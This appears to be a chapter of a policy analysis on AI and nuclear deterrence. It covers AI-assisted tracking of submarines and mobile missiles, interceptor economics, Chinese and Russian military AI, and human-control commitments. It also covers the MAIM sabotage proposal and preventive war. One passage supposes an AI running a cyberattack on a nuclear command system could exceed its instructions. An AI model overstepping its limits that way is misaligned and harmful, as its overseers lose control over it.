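The case for AI-assisted submarine hunting still rests mainly on forecasts. Navies keep their successes secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much AI has already helped. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to know where every submarine was in real time and destroy them all within minutes. If the United States had an independent 90 percent chance of finding each submarine, it would have a 73 percent chance of finding them all if China had three at sea, and a 53 percent chance if Russia had six.

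China's noisier submarines are probably at more risk than Russia's, but American forces may already be able to follow them without much help from AI.

### Assigning interceptors

The calculations in earlier sections assume that the defense fires four interceptors at once at each warhead. That wastes interceptors, because the first one often succeeds. If the defense could fire, check the result and fire again only when necessary, it would have the same 94 percent chance of stopping each warhead it engaged, and it would have interceptors left for others. The table assumes, as before, that each interceptor works half the time.

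| Method | Average interceptors used per warhead | Warheads engaged with 44 interceptors | Warheads engaged with 400 interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at once | 4 | 11 | 100 |
| Two, then two more if needed | 2.5 | 17 | 160 |
| One at a time, up to four | 1.9 | 23 | 213 |

AI could help by judging the results of each round of interceptors faster and choosing which interceptor to send at which object. But a warhead coasts through space for only 20 to 30 minutes, and each interceptor takes several minutes to reach it. There might be time for two rounds, but probably not four, however good the software is.

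Two rounds would make little difference to today's defense. If a quarter of China's truck-mounted missiles survived and 100 silos were loaded, two rounds would reduce the number of arriving warheads from about 40 to about 35. A larger defense would benefit more.

AI might also get better at telling warheads from decoys, but more computing power will not help if a balloon looks the same as a warhead to every sensor. Engineers also have no recordings of a real Chinese or Russian attack to train the AI on.

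In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the online commentator pimpale makes the much more ambitious projection that AI could make interceptors cheap enough for a superpower to afford thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in space. At the Congressional Budget Office's average of $22 million per satellite, 100,000 would cost $2.2 trillion, and they would need replacing about every five years. AI would have to cut that cost enormously, and the idea remains speculative.

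### AI in China's forces

China is pursuing many of the same abilities. Xi chaired a meeting on military AI in July 2026, according to Noude. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes bringing AI into military operations as one of Xi's top priorities.

There is much less evidence about AI in China's nuclear missiles. Saalman writes that AI could improve their guidance, help them choose flight paths and automate their response to missile defenses. Gliders are the most obvious candidates, because a glider that can change course needs guidance on when to turn. But most of this evidence describes what AI could do in a particular weapon rather than what China has installed. Saalman found no mention of China's main submarine-launched missiles in Chinese discussions of AI.

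Signs of AI in sensors are more specific. In 2015, a large state missile company began working on deep learning, a method that trains software on many examples, to recognize targets and combine data from several radars. The Chinese air force's early warning academy has reportedly developed AI to predict the paths of hypersonic gliders, which would help China defend against them.

Faster warning could help China launch its silo missiles before an attack landed, but AI could also make a false alarm look more convincing. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the main concern was missing a real attack. American military analysts did not share that emphasis. Richter and Tom also report that China praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. The writings are old by the standards of AI,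 but both examples suggest pressure for speed. The two military institutes' warning about false data shows that some Chinese officers see the risks of that speed.

### AI in Russia's forces

Very little is publicly known about AI in Russian nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues judged it likely that Russia, China and the United States would all explore nuclear uses of AI. Their forecast does not identify a Russian system that uses AI to order a launch.

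Perimeter's automatic mode, a Soviet design, is not good evidence of modern AI, because a system can transmit an order under fixed conditions without learning from data. Poseidon would have to navigate for days without human help, but that would not necessarily require modern AI either.

Russia has as much reason as China to fear better tracking, since about 200 of its ICBMs are on trucks. Because of secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether Russia has responded with AI of its own, so the lack of public evidence does not show that it has held back.

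### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. According to Saalman, Washington reportedly wanted to discuss managing competition responsibly, while Beijing wanted relief from American limits on technology. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

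Neither government has withdrawn the statement, but neither has done much to follow up on it. Cotton repeated the American commitment to human control in March 2025, after Trump returned to office. But the administration published no nuclear posture review that year, so it is unclear whether the formal 2022 policy still applies. China's November 2025 white paper calls for human control over "relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. China had used similar wording in 2021, before the agreement with Biden.

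Noude reports that by late November 2026, no official talks had followed to turn the 2024 statement into rules. According to Al Bayan, the announced results of that month's three-way summit in Shenzhen included nothing about AI in nuclear arsenals.

The 2024 statement also covers only the final decision. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, told the New York Times that nobody was handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI would shape all the information behind them. A president with full control over the decision could therefore still act on a false warning.

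In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. An analyst at U.S. Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to prepare the report, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on CNN. The forces called off the operation after officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The incident did not involve either country's nuclear forces, and officials had time to check the report. They would have far less time if a false report concerned incoming missiles.

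### The September 2026 proposals

In September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts published proposals for further safeguards, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only people should be able to start an AI-assisted cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command system. An AI might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack could not easily tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

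Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed banning AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted both governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they could not use the term for different amounts of automation. His third proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents, which would let one government tell the other that an attack was accidental or still under investigation.

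A hotline is useful only if both sides answer it, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. She thinks Chinese officials would not talk until their leaders had settled on a response, which could take days. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

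Rules like these could prevent some accidents, and a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems would address part of the fear of decapitation. But they would not address the main fear in the Chinese studies, that American commanders will deliberately use AI to find and destroy China's missiles. A limit on that use would be very hard to verify, because software that finds missile trucks in satellite images can be much the same as software that finds tanks.

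## What the build-ups suggest about a bid for superiority through AI

Chinese researchers fear that American AI will help find their missiles. Some American writers expect far more. They think a country well ahead in AI could disarm a nuclear rival, or weaken its retaliation so much that the leader would risk a war. The Russian and Chinese build-ups are the best recent evidence of how such a rival would react. An argument based on them has four steps:

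1. A state with a large lead in AI might gain the means to find, destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons.
2. The rival would foresee this and respond.
3. The Russian and Chinese record shows that a rival can respond well enough to keep a second strike, or to build one.
4. A bid for superiority through AI would therefore probably fail, and the leader would then face larger forces that could launch faster.

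### Who expects a decisive lead

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one of the boldest forecasts, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against nuclear deterrents. He expects AI to take over AI research, so that a small lead would quickly grow into a huge one.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang see the same possibility as a danger. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a state with sole access to it could invent and field weapons faster than anyone else and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They expect rivals to sabotage that state's project before it gets that far.

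In AI Frontiers in June 2026, Govind Pimpale forecast that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, expressed doubts about gaining superiority through AI in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they said that AI could help with each part of a disarming attack, but that the rival would keep adapting and the attacker would have almost no room for error. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) accepts that AI can now help track mobile targets that were once safe, but adds that no technological advantage lasts very long because others copy it or find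 something better.

### Speed

Russia took about 19 years after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty to field its first full regiment of Avangards. China was faster. It started digging silos about four years after it settled the scale of its new force, if Zhang is right that it did so in 2015–16, and by the end of 2025 it had probably loaded missiles into a third of them. The periods in AI forecasts are much shorter. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put superintelligence months to years after the full automation of AI research.

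That comparison is between a forecast about software and a record of building hardware, but the country leading in AI would have to build hardware too. The United States installed the last of its 44 ground-based interceptors 15 years after leaving the ABM Treaty, and the second stage of Golden Dome is due ten years after Trump's order. AI could shorten the design work, but Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind even an overnight breakthrough.

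Software for existing sensors is the exception. A program that finds missile trucks in images the United States already collects could enter service within months, and a rival might need years to counter it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that strategic forces generally take so long to modify that scientific progress could happen faster than they can be adapted.

Russia and China were not in a desperate hurry, so a frightened government may be able to do more than they did. *History, Strategy, and Technology* (Long 2026) describes a faster build-up. The Soviet nuclear force was small and very vulnerable in 1962, but by the end of the decade it roughly matched the American force in numbers and was much harder to destroy. The Soviet Union lagged far behind in military satellites and undersea warfare for much longer, for reasons that historians still do not fully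 understand. So a rival that can rebuild quickly in some areas cannot count on doing so in all of them.

### Cost

A rival can keep up with a defense as long as adding a warhead costs less than stopping one. In Pimpale's hypothetical example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender cannot win. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the advantage shifts to the defender. If both sides get the same AI and the two prices fall by the same proportion, the rival keeps its advantage. His forecast therefore depends on a lasting lead in AI. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics to whom Hendrycks and Khoja respond, think American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart.

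Pimpale supports his tenfold figure with the financial accounts of two American space launch companies. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 percent of what they do now, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce production costs by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale thinks much of that is possible, because production includes engineers' time and overpriced components. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

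Decoys matter more than any of these prices. If the defense fires four $100,000 interceptors at one warhead, it spends $400,000 to stop a $1 million missile. If the missile also releases nine decoys that the defense cannot tell from the warhead, the defense has to fire at all ten objects, which costs $4 million. The leader's AI would have to solve the decoy problem as well as making interceptors cheap.

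Interceptors in space start from a worse position on cost. By CBO's figures, the United States would spend about $17 billion every five years to counter each missile that China adds to a salvo. After a tenfold cut, it would still spend $1.7 billion, far more than a missile and its silo cost. The two sides' costs would be close only after a cut of about a hundredfold, to $170 million.

Hiding can also be cheap. Lalwani mentions fake launchers and netting over roads, and Winter-Levy suggests driving the trucks faster. None of this requires AI as good as the leader's. AI can help the side that hides, too. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), advises the American military to use AI for deception, among other things, and America's rivals could do the same.

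### Visibility

China could watch the United States install interceptors, and American satellites can count China's silos, but software can't be observed this way. Winter-Levy points out that if the United States used AI to get more out of the intelligence it already collects, its adversaries might not know that anything had changed. They would notice if it filled the oceans with sensors or built a huge missile defense.

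A rival that cannot see the leader's progress might miss a real breakthrough and respond too late, or it might respond to a breakthrough that never happened. Suppose China wants 33 of its truck-mounted launchers to survive an attack. If a quarter would survive, the 132 it has are enough. If American AI has reduced that share to one in twenty, it needs 660. A cautious planner who does not know which share is right has reason to build toward 660, even if the AI barely works.

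Russia has developed weapons against defenses that did not yet exist, and Chinese fears of American AI likewise go beyond the public evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats both technical progress and beliefs about it as causes of the risks that governments take with AI and nuclear weapons.

The leader would have trouble calming such fears because, although it could let inspectors count its interceptors, it could not prove that it had no program for finding submarines. It can at least avoid making them worse. Lalwani advises officials to be careful when talking about racing to build a wonder weapon.

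### Completeness

A leader that wants to escape retaliation has to defeat every system that could deliver a warhead. Against Russia in the 2030s, that might mean defeating silo-based missiles, truck-mounted missiles, submarine-launched missiles, bombers with cruise missiles, and Poseidon. If the leader had an independent 90 percent chance of completely defeating each of the five, its chance of defeating them all would be 59 percent. At 99 percent each, it would be 95 percent, which still leaves a one in twenty chance of losing cities.

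Uploading more warheads onto each missile increases the damage from any submarine the attacker fails to destroy. Suppose two Borei submarines survive and the country leading in AI has 400 interceptors that perform as assumed in earlier sections. With four warheads on each missile, about 34 warheads would get through. With six, about 98 would. Winter-Levy and Lalwani cite the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. The attacker also could not rehearse the attack. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

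The routes are not fully independent, though, which helps the attacker, because all of them need an order to fire. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to matter here, although he thinks they would mostly buy the attacker time. Russia has Perimeter in case normal command fails, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. China looks more exposed, because its crews need both warheads from storage and an order from the Central Military Commission.

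The leader might also settle for less than complete success. Winter-Levy describes an old dispute among nuclear strategists. One camp thinks that destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves nothing if the rest can still devastate the attacker. The other thinks there is a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. A leader who agrees with the second camp could be tempted by a capability that is far from perfect. The number of routes therefore protects a rival only if the leader finds the remaining damage unacceptable.

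### A five-year lead and a one-year lead

The table shows which responses a rival could complete between the day the leader pulls ahead in AI and the day the rival catches up, assuming it recognizes the danger immediately. Most of the completion times come from the Russian and Chinese programs. The time for silos assumes a government working at China's pace or a little faster, and the time for adopting launch on warning is a guess.

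| Response | Time needed | Five-year lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse launchers, mount stored warheads | Days to weeks | In time | In time |
| Adopt launch on warning, if the sensors exist | Months | In time | In time |
| Upload bombers and submarines | Days to months | In time | In time |
| Upload Russian ICBMs | Several years | Partly in time | Too late |
| Dig and fill new silos | 3 to 5 years | Barely in time | Too late |
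| Develop novel systems | 10 years or more | Too late | Too late |

Novel systems would help a rival against an AI breakthrough only if the rival had started developing them long before it. Poseidon, for example, could matter against an American breakthrough in 2032 because Russia was already working on it by 2014.

Even a timely response may not be enough. The next table uses the earlier calculations for China. It assumes that AI tracking leaves only one in twenty truck-mounted missiles intact and that all warheads are loaded on missiles. In the five-year scenario, the leader expands its force to 400 interceptors and China fills all its desert silos. In the one-year scenario, neither side has time to build anything.

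| | Arrivals if China absorbs the attack | Arrivals if China launches its silo missiles on warning |
|---|---|---|
| One-year lead: 44 interceptors, 100 loaded silos | 3 | 90 |
| Five-year lead: 400 interceptors, 320 loaded silos | 1.3 | 226 |

If China waits for an American attack to land before retaliating, five years of filling silos with missiles does not make up for the larger American defense. Launching on warning works in both cases, and China could adopt it quickly. That makes it the most effective response to a sudden AI lead, but it is also the response most likely to start a war by accident.

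These results would change if AI sped up the leader's factories as much as its software. If the United States could build 400 interceptors within the year, launching all 100 silo missiles on warning would land only about six warheads. Neither Russia nor China has faced a build-up like that, because both could follow American construction for years and adjust.

### Faster launches and automatic ones

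A rival that cannot rebuild in time could prepare to launch sooner, but the leading state could shorten the rival's warning time. Pimpale notes that a submarine-launched missile on a flattened path could cover 2,000 km in about ten minutes. If a satellite alert took four minutes to reach the command center, the rival would have about six minutes left to decide and fire.

The rival could also let lower-ranking officers or a machine launch its nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent. Automation could make retaliation harder to prevent and the threat of it more believable. An enemy might count on surviving leaders to see no point in retaliating after a first strike, but a machine would not reconsider. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026),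 in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their survey experiments, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that such threats may gain credibility precisely because people have less control.

### Sabotaging AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to attack the AI itself. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each government would watch the other's AI projects. If it saw a rival handing AI research over to large numbers of AI systems, it would threaten sabotage, then covertly spoil training runs and, if necessary, physically attack data centers. If each side expected this, neither would dare to bid for dominance.

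Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage is practical because the largest data centers are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI labs is lax, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. They also stress that sabotage would stop the dangerous project beforehand, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. Sabotage could therefore work even if nobody learned who did it.

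But the saboteur would have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than the plan assumes. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that opposes building superintelligence, calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. AI researchers are also divided on red lines. One interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying exactly what would trigger one.

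Critics also doubt that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. His RAND colleague Iskander Rehman and others point out that a country loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be worthwhile even if it only slowed the project or pushed it toward safer methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that sabotage would slow AI rather than stop it. But if developers made their systems resistant to sabotage, a rival's only remaining option would be missile attacks on data centers, which the paper calls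 "a dangerously unstable situation".

The build-ups offer little support for the prediction that rivals would sabotage a bid for superiority through AI. In more than 20 years, Russia and China built more weapons but never attacked the American interceptors or the factories that made them. However, both had plenty of time and a response that worked, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a rival with neither would act.

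Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* reported in November 2026 that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities had still not succeeded. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but these belonged to a company, and neither country had nuclear weapons.

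The country that is ahead might also consider sabotage. In September 2026, Jacob Stokes of CNAS proposed that Washington consider military strikes on Chinese data centers if China came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the United States did. AGI means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. According to WinFuture's German news report *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), the arms analyst William Hartung called the idea reckless and Chinese state media likened it to terrorism.

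### Striking first or bargaining

A rival that expects to lose its second strike could start a war while it still has one. The fear behind this, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling," is that the leader might use its AI advantage to end the rival's existence as an independent state. A risk of nuclear war might seem acceptable by comparison. According to Import AI, a RAND study found that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring decisive military advantages, especially if they expect those advantages to come quickly and last. This suggests that forecasts like Aschenbrenner's could make war more likely if governments believed them.

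A full nuclear strike on the United States would be close to suicide, since American submarines would survive it. A rival is more likely to attack satellites or data centers, or to threaten nuclear war over a smaller dispute while the threat is still believable.

Bargaining would be much safer. Pimpale doubts it would work, because the leader has no reason to sign a treaty that benefits only the laggard, but a treaty that keeps the rival from launching on warning would benefit the leader too. Without one, a false alarm could lead China to launch more than 200 warheads at the United States. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both countries.

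Limits on interceptors would be easier to verify than limits on AI. The rival would also have more to offer early on, when it could still threaten to expand its arsenal. Perry World House thinks Cold War-style treaties are unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers", but that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than most.

The leader could also make promises without a treaty. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China each promise not to attack the other's AI projects, while making their own societies and data centers harder to cripple. His proposal depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, the other would have little reason to trust such a promise.

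### Winning without threatening nuclear forces

The strongest reply to this argument is that a country leading in AI might not need to threaten its rival's nuclear forces. It could grow much richer, dominate world trade, win over its rival's allies, and build conventional forces that no neighbor could resist. The rival would still have its missile silos and submarines, but they would be nearly useless against any of this.

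Winter-Levy answers with the example of North Korea, which the United States and South Korea can rarely force to do anything it strongly opposes, even though together they have about a thousand times its wealth. He also points out that the United States did not win in Vietnam or Afghanistan despite its enormous technological superiority. He concludes that as long as a country can destroy its enemy's cities, there is a limit to what the enemy can demand.

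A nuclear deterrent protects a government's survival much better than its influence. North Korea is safe from invasion, but it is poor and isolated, and neither Xi nor Putin would accept that position. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with a larger nuclear stockpile than the American one. Its weapons protected it from attack but could not make its economy work or hold its republics together. A country that led in AI could hope to prevail over a nuclear-armed rival in the same way, without attacking it.

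The Russian and Chinese build-ups cannot show how a nuclear power would respond to that kind of defeat, because both governments were responding to weapons that might one day disarm them. Russia's threats during the war in Ukraine suggest that a government that is weakening in other ways may rely more on its nuclear weapons. But Russia was fighting a war in a neighboring country, and no nuclear power has yet fallen behind as quickly as the boldest AI forecasts imply.
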